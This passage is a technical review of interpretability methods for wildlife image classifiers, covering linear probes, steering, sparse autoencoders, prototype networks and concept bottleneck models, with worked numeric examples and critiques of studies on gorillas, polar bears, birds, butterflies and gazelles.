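Nolting and colleagues also asked which training photographs had determined the direction of the sex probe. A linear probe's weights can be written as a weighted sum of its training activations, so its score for a new photograph x divides into one contribution from each training photograph i:

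contribution of i = λ_i (h_i · h_x)

The coefficient λ_i comes from fitting the probe. In a support vector machine, a linear classifier designed to separate two groups by the widest gap, λ_i is zero for all photographs except those on the edge of the gap or on the wrong side of that edge. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) uses this property to keep such explanations short.

Suppose the probe has one male photograph with activations (2, 1) and one female photograph with activations (0, 1), and their coefficients are 0.5 and −0.5. The weights are 0.5 × (2, 1) − 0.5 × (0, 1) = (1, 0). For a new photograph with activations (3, 2), the male photograph contributes 0.5 × 8 = 4 and the female photograph contributes −0.5 × 2 = −1. The total is 3, which equals (1, 0) · (3, 2).

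Blackbacks were about four times as common among the photographs that determined the gorilla probe's direction as in the training set. This is because they lie closer to the boundary between the sexes than typical silverbacks, which do little to fix its position. No single gorilla was essential, since the AUROC changed by at most 0.016 when Nolting and colleagues removed each one in turn and refitted the probe. Some removals improved the AUROC, so a photograph can strongly influence the probe's direction without improving its performance.

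This method explains where the probe's direction came from, but not why the network represents sex. Konz and colleagues studied the second question for their snake probe. They removed the 10,000 images that seemed most important to the concept from the network's own training set, retrained the network, and fitted new probes, which were as accurate as the originals. The network therefore did not depend on a small set of examples to represent snakes, so deleting a few suspicious photographs may not remove an unwanted concept.

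### Nursing infants

Researchers can also trace a probe's contributions back to pixels. For most photographs, the resulting heatmaps highlighted the face and parts of the body that differ between the sexes. But in photographs of nursing females, they often also highlighted the infant.

A nursing infant is strong evidence that an adult is female, but it isn't one of the adult's own physical features. If the probe relies on infants, it may do worse on females without them, or score a silverback as more female when an infant is beside him. Nolting and colleagues call this a potential shortcut, and the heatmaps alone cannot confirm that the probe uses it. An auditor could replace the infant with generated fur or vegetation, then compare the change in the probe's score with the change from replacing a patch of the same size elsewhere in the image. Comparing females with and without infants would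 show how much of the AUROC depends on the cue.

Another weakness of the heatmaps is that many of the gorilla photographs have similar representations, so different training photographs produce much the same map. Ten maps that highlight the face are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Nolting and colleagues did use each photograph's average colour as the baseline, which avoids the problem of the vanishing black cap, a problem that matters for dark gorillas.

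Even if the infant affects the probe, the re-identification model may not use it to match individuals. The heatmaps explain only the probe's prediction of sex. To test the model itself, the auditor would have to remove the infant from the image and see whether the model ranks different gorillas as most similar.

### Polar bears and their zoos

A probe can learn a shortcut of its own when the property it is meant to find varies with the background. Nolting and colleagues faced this problem with videos of 13 polar bears from Zuerl, Dirauf and colleagues (2023), in *PolarBearVidID*. Bears in the same zoo share a background and camera position, and two of the six zoos had only females:

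| Zoo | Females | Males |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 2 | 0 |
| Vienna | 2 | 0 |
| Nuremberg | 1 | 1 |
| Neumünster | 1 | 1 |
| Karlsruhe | 1 | 1 |
| Hannover | 2 | 1 |

Holding out one bear at a time still lets the probe predict sex from the enclosure. When the test bear is one of the two Berlin females, the other is in the training set, so the probe can learn to associate the Berlin enclosure with females. Suppose a rule uses only location, labelling every bear in Berlin and Vienna female and giving all the others the same score. Of the 4 × 9 = 36 pairs of a male and a female, it orders 16 correctly and ties on 20. Each tie counts as half, so its AUROC is (16 + 10) / 36 = 0.72.

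The bias goes the other way in Nuremberg. Holding out the male leaves only a female there, so a probe that relies on the enclosure will tend to classify him as female. The overall score may be too high or too low, and the auditor cannot tell which from the score alone.

Nolting and colleagues also held out one zoo at a time, which prevents the probe from relying on enclosures in its training data. The best AUROC was 1.0, but the held-out set had only two bears, and Nolting and colleagues rightly treat the result as preliminary. If each bear gets one average score, the AUROC depends on ordering a single pair, so a probe that guesses will score 1.0 half the time. Choosing the best layer makes a perfect score by chance even more likely.

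The same data could be better used by testing each of the four mixed zoos with a probe trained on the other zoos and checking whether the male scores highest. Random scores would rank the male highest in all four with a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3, or 1 in 24, so even a perfect result would be only moderately strong evidence. More video of the same 13 bears would hardly help, because there are too few bears and zoos.

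### What steering leaves open

Steering can produce activations that no photograph would. Nolting and colleagues' check covers only the final representation, so intermediate activations could still be unnatural. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses two further tests on language models. One scales the steering vector to the size of a natural difference between two inputs. The other replaces one layer's activations with those from a real input. For gorillas, the auditor could shift a female's activations by the average difference between the sexes, or replace them with those from a photograph of a male in a similar pose. If the predictions change only when the shift is several times the natural difference, the direction probably matters little in ordinary photographs.

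The best direction for detecting a property may also be the wrong one for steering. In the brightness example, adding the probe's weights (1, −1) to the bright female's activations (2, 3) gives (3, 2), which represents a male in a slightly darker photograph. Adding the difference in means gives (4, 3), which represents a male in the same scene. The probe is better at identifying sex, but steering with it also changes the brightness, which could account for some of the effect on the output. Nolting and colleagues steered along the probe's direction, but an auditor should try both directions.

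Steering also does not separate properties that usually occur together. Male gorillas are larger than females and differ from them in shape, so a model that uses only body size would also respond to steering along the sex direction. Nolting and colleagues acknowledge that separating sex and age from such cues would require datasets with more detailed labels. An auditor who has shown that a model uses sex therefore still needs edited or carefully matched photographs to find out which visible traits are involved.

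A failure to steer is also hard to interpret. The model may not use the property, or it may use it in a way that one direction in one layer cannot capture. The weak results for age fit either explanation.

All these methods also require someone to name the property and label examples of it. Nolting and colleagues found only two other suitable datasets, because few have enough known individuals with reliable labels for sex or age. Labels for background blur, camera model or the photographer's habits are probably even rarer. Sparse autoencoders search for directions without such labels, but someone still has to work out what the directions mean.

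## Finding unlabelled features with sparse autoencoders

An auditor without labels could examine the representation one entry at a time, looking for what the photographs with the highest values for that entry have in common. This often fails because a single entry can be high for several unrelated things, such as pale wing bars, birch bark and car headlights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents more properties than it has entries by giving each property its own direction. With thousands of properties and only 768 entries, the directions have to overlap, and each entry contributes to many of them.

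Any one photograph has only a few of these properties, so it may be possible to work out which ones are present. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that does this by rewriting a representation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set.

### Training an autoencoder and using it

The autoencoder has an encoder, which computes a list of feature values f from the representation h, and a decoder, which turns f back into an approximation ĥ:

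f = ReLU(W_enc (h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU keeps every feature value at zero or above. The columns of W_dec are the directions d_1, d_2 and so on, so ĥ is the sum f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … plus the constant b_dec. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

L = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ_i f_i

The squared distance measures how badly the autoencoder reconstructs h. The sum penalises large feature values and pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Training also keeps every direction at length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve all the feature values and double the lengths of the directions, which would lower the penalty without setting any more values to zero. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values for each input.

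The loss contains no species names or trait labels. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on 100 million patch representations of ImageNet photographs, taken from the eleventh of a vision transformer's 12 layers. Each representation had 768 entries, and the autoencoder had 24,576 features. The researchers chose λ and the learning rate by looking at the features different settings produced, so human judgement affected the features before anyone named them.

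With a trained autoencoder, the auditor can then:

1. Run photographs through the classifier and the encoder, and record every feature's value in each patch.
2. Pick a feature, collect the images with the highest values, and give the feature a provisional name.
3. Change that feature's value in a photograph, usually to zero, and decode the new list.
4. Add back whatever part of h the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct.
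5. Run the rest of the classifier and compare the class scores with the original ones.

### Removing one of two directions

In the three-species example, h was (2, 1) and the scores were 3, 2 and 0. Suppose an autoencoder has found a wing-bar direction (0.6, 0.8) and a reeds direction (1, 0), and gives each a value of 1.25 for this photograph. The reconstruction is (0.75, 1) + (1.25, 0) = (2, 1), which is exactly h. The auditor removes each feature in turn and recomputes the scores with the same weights.

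| Edit | h | Score A | Score B | Score C | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Wing bar removed | (1.25, 0) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Reeds removed | (0.75, 1) | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.24 |

A and B tie without the wing bar. Removing the reeds lowers both scores by 1.25, so A keeps its lead. If the names are right, the classifier uses the wing bar to tell A from B, and the reeds only help to rule out C.

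Real reconstructions are imperfect. Suppose the encoder had given the reeds a value of 1, making ĥ (1.75, 1) and leaving an error of (0.25, 0). Decoding without the wing bar would then give (1, 0), and part of the fall in A's score would come from the error. Adding the error back gives (1.25, 0), as in the table. The complete edit is therefore the same as steering along one direction:

h′ = h + (f′_i − f_i) d_i

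The sparsity penalty can also merge a field mark and its usual habitat into one feature. If the bar and the reeds always occurred together in these proportions, one direction along (2, 1) with a value of √5 ≈ 2.24 would reconstruct h equally well. Its penalty would be 2.24λ instead of 2.5λ, so training would favour it. Removing this merged feature would reduce all three scores to 0, and an auditor who had named it "wing bar" would overestimate the bar's contribution to them.

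### Editing features in bird photographs

Stevens and colleagues tried the whole procedure on birds. They added a linear classifier to CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. The classifier was 79.9% accurate on the 200 species in CUB-200. The user selects part of a photograph, such as a blue jay's wing, and the software shows example images for the features with the highest total values there. The user then lowers the value of one feature and sees whether the predicted species changes.

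| Photograph | Suppressed feature | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | Blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker |
| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird |
| Canada warbler | Black necklace | Wilson's warbler |
| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow |

All four changes make sense to a birder. A Wilson's warbler, for instance, looks somewhat like a Canada warbler without the necklace. But Stevens and colleagues chose these examples and give no overall success rate. The new names are also weaker evidence than they seem, because if Clark's nutcracker already had the classifier's second-highest score, almost any edit that lowered the blue jay's score would have produced it. An auditor should record which species ranks second before the edit and also suppress other features of similar strength on the same patches.

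Their test on scenes has a better built-in comparison. They suppressed a "sand" feature in every patch of a beach photograph, and a classifier that labels each patch changed its sand labels to earth or water but left the other labels largely unchanged. Suppressing a "car" feature in another photograph removed a van from the labels as well, so the feature covered more than cars.

Stevens and colleagues also compared CLIP with DINOv2, which learned from images alone. One CLIP feature responded to pictures of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and a Copacabana pavement pattern, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest DINOv2 feature also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but its strongest examples in ImageNet were lamps. Another CLIP feature responded to crashes in both photographs and cartoons, and DINOv2 again had no equivalent. Stevens and colleagues attribute the difference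 to CLIP's training on captions. This is plausible, but DINOv2 may spread the same information over several features, or a second autoencoder might have found a single feature for it.

### Rediscovering known traits

In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders find things that people have already named. They trained the autoencoders on DINOv3's representations of ImageNet photographs, then checked the features against ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have labelled every region. For each of 151 classes, such as "person", they found the feature that best predicted which patches belonged to the class. They defined coverage as the share of classes for which that feature's average precision was at least 0.3.

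| Method | Mean average precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| k-means (groups similar patches) | 0.031 | 2.6% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.093 | 7.9% |
| Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation | 0.088 | 7.9% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 0.224 | 26.4% |
| Best autoencoder variant | 0.389 | 57.6% |

The autoencoders had 16,384 features, and so more chances of a good match than principal component analysis, whose reported version used 256 components. But k-means had 16,384 clusters and did worst, so the number of candidates doesn't explain the whole gap.

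Beattie and colleagues then trained an autoencoder on 56,300 fish images and tested it on 4,600 others with ten labelled body parts. Seven of the ten parts reached the 0.3 threshold. Parts that covered more patches were easier to find, which suggests that small field marks may be hard to find.

The most relevant test for species identification used *Heliconius* butterflies. Two species, *H. erato* and *H. melpomene*, have evolved almost identical wing patterns in many places, and biologists separate them by subtle traits. The researchers trained autoencoders on 24,800 *Heliconius* images and ranked the features by how well they separated the two species in each of three mimic pairs. They took each feature's highest value in each image and calculated

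selectivity = 2 × |AUROC − 0.5|

A feature with an AUROC of 0.9 or 0.1 has a selectivity of 0.8, and one that separates nothing has a selectivity of 0. The ranking needs species labels but no trait labels.

In all three pairs, the top feature matched a known diagnostic trait: the fringe of the hindwing, the shape of its rays, or the position of the forewing's red patch. For each pair, three to five of the five highest-ranked features matched known traits. One of the top images turned out to be a mislabelled *H. erato*.

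A single expert, who was also a co-author, made these judgements, and someone who knows the diagnostic traits may readily see one in a highlighted patch of wing. A better check would mix in low-ranked features without telling the expert which were which. High selectivity can also arise by chance. With 20 photographs of each butterfly, the best of 16,384 unrelated features would have a selectivity of roughly 0.7, so the auditor should recalculate selectivity on new specimens. If the specimens of one species came from a different collection, differences in lighting could separate the species as well as any trait. Beattie and colleagues present the work as a test of the method and leave the discovery of unknown traits to future studies.

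### Turning features into written traits

*Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) used features to write trait descriptions for specimens in BIOSCAN-5M, a large collection of insect images. The researchers selected features that made up a larger share of the active features in a species than in its genus. Software drew boxes around the patches where those features were strong, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that takes images and text, described what was in the boxes. For each description, the model was given three images and asked to list the traits they shared. This produced about 80,000 descriptions of 19,000 images, covering 736 species.

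Three people rated samples of 30 descriptions on a five-point scale. The average was 3.15 when the model saw only the images and 3.91 when it also had the boxes. That gap is about four times its standard error if the reported spreads are across descriptions, so it probably isn't due to chance. However, the raters were the paper's authors. The two kinds of description also look different, because the model without boxes lists every body part and so has more chances to make a mistake.

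The ratings measure whether a description is correct, not whether it helps to identify the species. "Leg: Thin, elongated, light brown, segmented" is the rating guide's example of a perfect description, but the paper uses it for two species of spider. A botanist would not put "leaf: green, flat" in a key, even though it is true. To measure how much the descriptions help, the researchers could have asked experts to pick the right species from several close relatives using only the description.

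Pahuja and colleagues also trained BioCLIP further on the descriptions and tested it on photographs of live insects. Accuracy rose from 34.8% to 39.9%. But further training on the same images with species names alone gave 39.6%, so the descriptions added only 0.3 percentage points.

Some boxes contained only background. In one example, the 72-billion-parameter model correctly found no shared traits in the boxes, while a smaller version described a transparent wing. A feature can therefore pass the comparison between species and genus without marking any part of the animal, and this may not be clear from the written description.

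### What the top images leave uncertain

People and language models usually name a feature from the images that activate it most strongly. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes the standard automatic version, in which a model receives those images, sometimes with the inactive patches hidden or a heatmap overlaid, and writes a description. But the images may all share several properties. If they all show white tail feathers on birds in flight, the feature could represent the colour, the spread tail or flight.

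Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) address this in *From Activation to Intervention* by generating images from edited representations. They raise or lower a feature's value on the patches where it is strongest, pass the changed representation through the last layer, and use a decoder to produce the corresponding image. In the tail example, raising the feature made the feathers a brighter white, which suggests that the feature represents colour rather than pose or flight.

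They tested different kinds of evidence on 1,000 features per dataset and model. For each feature, GPT-5.6-Terra received an explanation and had to pick which of two similar photographs had the higher feature value. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the results for DINOv3 features on CUB-200 and NABirds, another collection of bird photographs.

| Evidence | NABirds | CUB-200 |
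|---|---|---|
| Written description based on the top images | 62.8% | 59.0% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| Top images and edited pictures | 68.2% | 65.4% |
| Top images and low-value images | 73.0% | 70.3% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 71.4% |

Written descriptions were the least useful, although most audits would report features in that form. The pairs were deliberately difficult, but many pairs of species are difficult too. Adding low-value images helped more than adding edited pictures, and it requires no decoder. The edited pictures gave a further small improvement in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and model.

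The researchers excluded features with more than 20% of their activation on the background, which limits what their results can show about habitat. When they fed the edited pictures back into the model, the feature had moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. For features of the classification token, which they edited indirectly through groups of patch features, the figure was 87.0%. The decoder may also add things that usually accompany a mark, so a change in the picture isn't necessarily part of the feature.

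A feature that is strongest on the background does not necessarily represent habitat. Gu and colleagues found one that was weaker on the bird than on the background, which they interpret as helping the model detect that an object is present.

Automatic scores are not enough to judge how well a feature's name fits. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that standard interpretability measures for vision autoencoders did not correlate with one another. An audit should also allow for features that have no good name. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students rated features, and the categories included features with several unrelated meanings and features with no identifiable meaning.

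### Features that change with the settings

The size of the autoencoder affects which features it finds. A larger one may split a wing-bar feature into separate features for bars on brown birds and on grey birds. In a related problem called absorption, a general feature stays at zero when a more specific feature covers the case. Either problem can mislead an auditor, because removing one wing-bar feature may barely change the score if another remains.

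One response is to use Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested sets of features together. The first few hundred features, for example, must reconstruct h reasonably well without the rest. This encourages general features to come early and stay general. In Beattie and colleagues' test on scenes, nesting the features raised coverage from 26.4% to 40.5%, and adding TopK raised it to 57.6%.

Features also vary when the settings stay the same and only the random starting weights change. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features recurred between runs for one layer of a language model. They conclude that features are a useful way to divide up a representation, not a complete list of what the model uses. For the vision model DINOv2, *Archetypal SAE* (2025) measured a similarity of about 0.5 between the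 features from different runs, where 1 would mean identical sets, and proposed a more stable design. But *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) traced the reported stability to giving every run the same starting directions, and found that the new design had no advantage without this.

Variation between runs matters less if the unstable features are unimportant. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that recurring features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct representations and make predictions. Groups of unstable features often covered the same small set of dimensions in every run but divided it differently. For example, in two dimensions, one run might find (1, 0) and (0, 1) while another finds (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Removing a single feature would then have different effects in the two runs, but removing both would have the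 same effect.

The auditor can train several autoencoders and keep only the features that have a close match in most of them. The autoencoders' settings also need to be checked this way, because they can affect how many features are stable. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable when each input could have up to 64 active features, but almost none were stable when the limit was 256.

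### Random directions as a baseline

Korznikov and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that autoencoders can score well without finding the right features. They built artificial 100-entry representations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common, so an autoencoder could easily miss a rare field mark even if its reconstruction is good.

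They also compared normal autoencoders for language models with versions in which some weights were fixed at random values or limited in how far they could move from them. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the normal ones, and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits, against 0.72. One version required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. That leaves considerable room for learning, so the results do not show that training is useless, but an auditor should run the same tests on a restricted autoencoder before taking a good score as evidence that the features are real.

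Pahuja and colleagues respond to such criticism by saying that they use features only to propose parts of an image worth describing, and then check the descriptions. This is a reasonable defence for trait discovery, where a bad suggestion wastes a few minutes of an expert's time, but an audit of what a classifier relies on needs stronger evidence.

A developer can avoid a separate autoencoder by making the model's own representation sparse. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) added a ReLU to CLIP's final layer, made the layer 72 times larger and trained the model from scratch. The model averaged 75.6% accuracy on six standard tests, compared with 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP. By contrast, replacing another CLIP model's representations with an autoencoder's reconstructions reduced accuracy by 1–2%. Because the sparse approach requires training a new model, it cannot help someone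 auditing a finished one.

### When a feature looks like a field mark

Suppose an autoencoder trained on a warbler classifier has a feature whose top images all show pale wing bars. An auditor can conclude only that the feature is highly active in some photographs with wing bars. To find out whether it represents the bars rather than the habitat, the auditor needs to compare how often it is active in photographs with and without wing bars in each habitat.

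| | Reeds | Scrub |
|---|---|---|
| Wing bar visible | 90% | 30% |
| Wing bar hidden | 60% | 5% |

The feature depends on the wing bar in both habitats, but even more on the reeds. Its top images would probably show barred birds in reeds, so "wing bar" would be an understandable but misleading name.

If the feature passes this test, the auditor still has to show that the classifier uses it. Suppose removing the feature from the classifier's activations for 100 photographs of the species reduces correct identifications from 90 to 70, while removing other equally strong features from the same patches reduces them to 86 on average. The extra 16 errors are good evidence that the classifier depends on this feature. Painting out the bar in the photographs should lower both the feature's value and the species' score. If it lowers the score but not the feature's value, the classifier is getting information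 about the bar through something other than this feature.

The autoencoder must also be trained on activations from the classifier being audited. Beattie et al. and Pahuja et al. studied general-purpose models, so the features they found show what those models represent. A butterfly classifier built on DINOv3 might not use the hindwing fringe at all.

Failing to find a wing-bar feature is weak evidence that the classifier ignores wing bars. Wing bars may be too rare or too small for the autoencoder to learn a feature for them, or they may be represented across several features. An auditor who already suspects that the classifier uses a particular mark will usually learn more by training a linear probe on a few hundred labelled photographs and painting out the mark to see whether the prediction changes.

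## Models that compare parts or named traits

Most of the methods so far examine an already trained classifier. A developer can instead build one that computes its answer from evidence people can inspect. Prototype networks compare parts of a new photograph with stored parts of training photographs. Concept bottleneck models predict named traits, such as a pale wing bar, and then use the trait scores to choose a species.

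### Matching parts of a bird

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced a prototype network called ProtoPNet and tested it on birds. It identifies a bird in four steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid. Each of the 49 cells holds a list of numbers representing one patch of the image.
2. The model compares every cell with every prototype, a list of the same length stored from a patch of a training photograph.
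3. For each prototype, it keeps only the best match in the photograph.
4. It multiplies these similarity scores by weights and adds them up to get a score for each species.

The similarity between a cell z and a prototype p depends on the squared distance between them, d² = |z − p|²:

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The constant ε keeps the similarity finite when the match is perfect. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.01 gives a similarity of 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head had a similarity of 6.499 to a stored head of that species, and the wing had 4.392 to a stored wing. With weights of 1, these two parts would add 10.891 to the species' score.

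Training pulls patches towards prototypes of their own species and pushes them away from those of other species. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch representation from a training photograph of the same species, so the model can display it as a piece of that photograph. A final stage adjusts the weights and shrinks those that make a match with one species lower the score of another.

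Chen and colleagues assigned ten prototypes to each of the 200 species in CUB-200 and used photographs cropped to the bird. They built ProtoPNet on six ordinary networks. The effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.5 percentage points (81.5% to 78.0%) to a gain of 2.9 (75.1% to 78.0%). Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but the combined model had 6,000 prototypes.

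Showing only the strongest matches can mislead, as *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) illustrates with two species of penguin. Suppose the strongest match is a royal penguin's beak, with a similarity of 8, and every prototype has a weight of 10 for its own species. If the other royal prototype scores 1 and two emperor prototypes score 7 each, the totals are 90 for royal and 140 for emperor. The model picks emperor, but someone who saw only the beak match would expect royal. A complete explanation from one ProtoPNet for birds contains 2,000 similarity scores.

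### From traits to species

A concept bottleneck model uses one network to predict a score for each trait and a second, often just a set of weights, to turn the trait scores into species scores. Suppose such a model has to separate the two warblers using three traits. The photograph shows species A, but its wing bar is in shadow, so the model gives the bar a probability of only 0.2.

| Trait | Predicted probability | Weight for A | Weight for B | Adds to A | Adds to B |
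|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale wing bar | 0.2 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Pale eyebrow | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Dark legs | 0.6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Total | | | | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The model predicts species B, and softmax gives A a probability of 0.40. A birder who can see the bar changes its value from 0.2 to 1 and leaves the other traits unchanged. A's score rises to 4.9 while B's stays at 2.1, so the model now predicts species A, with a probability of 0.94.

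In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tried this with 112 traits on the CUB-200 bird dataset. They trained the two stages either jointly or independently. When trained independently, the second stage learned from the true traits. They also made a version of the dataset in which each species had one type of background in training and a different type in testing.

| Model | Accuracy, original photographs | Accuracy, changed backgrounds |
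|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82.5% | 37.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 80.1% | 51.8% |
| Independent bottleneck | 76.0% | 51.8% |

Koh and colleagues explain that several species share each trait, so the trait appears against several backgrounds and the model is less likely to associate it with any one background. The bottleneck models still misidentified almost half the birds when the backgrounds changed.

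Correcting traits by hand also raised accuracy substantially, although it usually took corrections to more than one group of traits (all the wing colours, for example, formed a group). The independent bottleneck benefited most. But Koh and colleagues simulated the corrections and assumed they were always right. They had also given every photograph of a species the same traits, based on a majority vote, so each correction gave the model some information about the right species that a person looking at the photograph might not have had.

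### Telling male gazelles from female ones

In *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification*, Boneh Shitrit, Kedem and colleagues (2026) tested prototypes for telling male from female gazelles in 1,833 cropped camera-trap images of adults, 1,244 of them female. Males have thick, ringed horns 22–30 cm long, while females have thinner, smoother horns 6–11 cm long. The horns are often blurred or hidden, so wildlife managers also look at the neck and build.

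Each prototype in this model is a set of 4 to 11 patch representations that can match patches anywhere in the image, so one set can cover two separate horns. The matching step makes two members of a set less likely to match the same patch, and it can leave a member unmatched when no patch resembles it, as when a gazelle in profile shows only one horn. An unmatched member still counts in the average, so if three members of a set of four score 0.8 and the other is unmatched, the set scores about 2.4 / 4 = 0.6.

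The patch representations come from DINOv3, which Boneh Shitrit and colleagues left unchanged. They tested the model on 240 images from eight cameras.

| Model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on DINOv3 | 0.891 |
| Sets of parts | 0.878 |
| Sets of parts, habitat prototypes removed | 0.874 |
| Single-patch prototypes | 0.838 |
| Ordinary network from earlier work | 0.758 |
| Best prototype network from earlier work | 0.754 |

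The linear probe is the fairest comparison because it uses the same representations as the model with sets of parts. It identified only about three more of the 240 images correctly, so the loss in accuracy from using parts is small and uncertain. The large gain over the earlier ordinary network probably comes mostly from DINOv3.

Boneh Shitrit and colleagues split the images by camera, but they treated the same location in summer and winter as two sites, so some test images may show places that also appear in the training set.

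The most influential prototypes fell on the horns, the neck and upper chest, and the middle of the body, the areas that field guides describe. The three that captured habitat had the least influence, and removing them hardly changed the results. This is encouraging, but the study only illustrates the match with expert traits through example images and does not measure it against parts marked by experts. A prototype on the horns could also respond to their length, their thickness or how sharply they stand out.

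Boneh Shitrit and colleagues conclude that the model relies on anatomy rather than habitat. Removing the habitat prototypes does not fully establish this. Because DINOv3 is a vision transformer, its representation of a horn patch may also contain information about the vegetation. Replacing the backgrounds while keeping the gazelles would test the conclusion directly.

### When a match does not look like one

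A patch can be close to a prototype in the network's representation without looking like it to a person. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) changed pixels in bird photographs by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for people to notice. ProtoPNet then matched a prototype of a head to a bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than it had given the real head, though it still named the right species.

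These changes were deliberate, and ordinary photographs are unlikely to contain them. Hoffmann and colleagues ran another experiment that is more worrying for field work. They trained ProtoPNets after heavily compressing the images of half the species as JPEGs. When they tested the models on uncompressed photographs of those species, the similarity scores dropped sharply, although the pictures looked almost the same. If most photographs of one species come from a website that compresses its images, a prototype network could use the compression as a shortcut while displaying a wing as a plausible explanation. Training on more varied or deliberately altered images made the models more robust but less accurate.

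A prototype's score often depends on parts of the image outside the highlighted patch, according to *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023). The same problem affects Grad-CAM. The paper proposes ways to measure this misalignment and a method to compensate for it.

Prototypes can also show the background. Chen and colleagues noticed that such prototypes usually resemble patches from several species, so they automatically remove prototypes that do. This would probably miss a prototype of a reedbed that appears with only one species, which is the kind of background an auditor most needs to find. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers, describes a repair in which people mark misleading prototypes and further training discourages the model from learning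 them again. This works poorly when one prototype mixes several things, so *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) splits a mixed prototype into two.

*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) alters the image to find out which property of a part matters. If changing a wing's colour barely changes its similarity to the prototype, the match probably depends on something else, such as shape. Perturbation tests like this also work on ordinary classifiers, but here the auditor can measure each prototype's score as well as the final answer.

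A match can look more convincing without explaining the model's decision more faithfully. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) reports prototypes that resemble the input about 17% more closely than those of the best earlier model, according to two automatic measures of visual similarity. Users may well prefer such matches, but the measures do not test whether the model used the shared appearance to reach its decision.

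### Hidden information in trait scores

Trait scores can carry information about the species that has nothing to do with the named trait, a problem called concept leakage. Suppose two warbler species both have a pale eyebrow, but the model's eyebrow score is 0.92 for species A and 0.88 for species B because the backgrounds in their photos differ. The second stage can still use this score to separate the species by multiplying it by 100 and subtracting 90, which gives 2 for A and −2 for B.

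*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

I = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H measures uncertainty about the species y, c is the list of traits rounded to present or absent, and ĉ is the list of exact scores. If the warblers are equally common and the eyebrow is the only trait, the rounded trait leaves one bit of uncertainty and the exact score leaves none, so the leakage is one bit.

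Training the two stages separately does not prevent leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues trained a network to score handwritten digits for "is a 4" and "is a 5", using images that contained neither. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. The second network was right 69% of the time, although the true values of the two traits would have allowed only 50%.

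Rounding the scores removes the difference between 0.92 and 0.88, and *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) found that rounding prevented leakage in tests with uninformative traits. Rounding does not help if the model recognises the species first and then gives all the traits that usually go with it. Training with species-wide labels, as Koh and colleagues did, rewards this behaviour, because a photograph that shows only a bird's head still has labels for its legs and tail.

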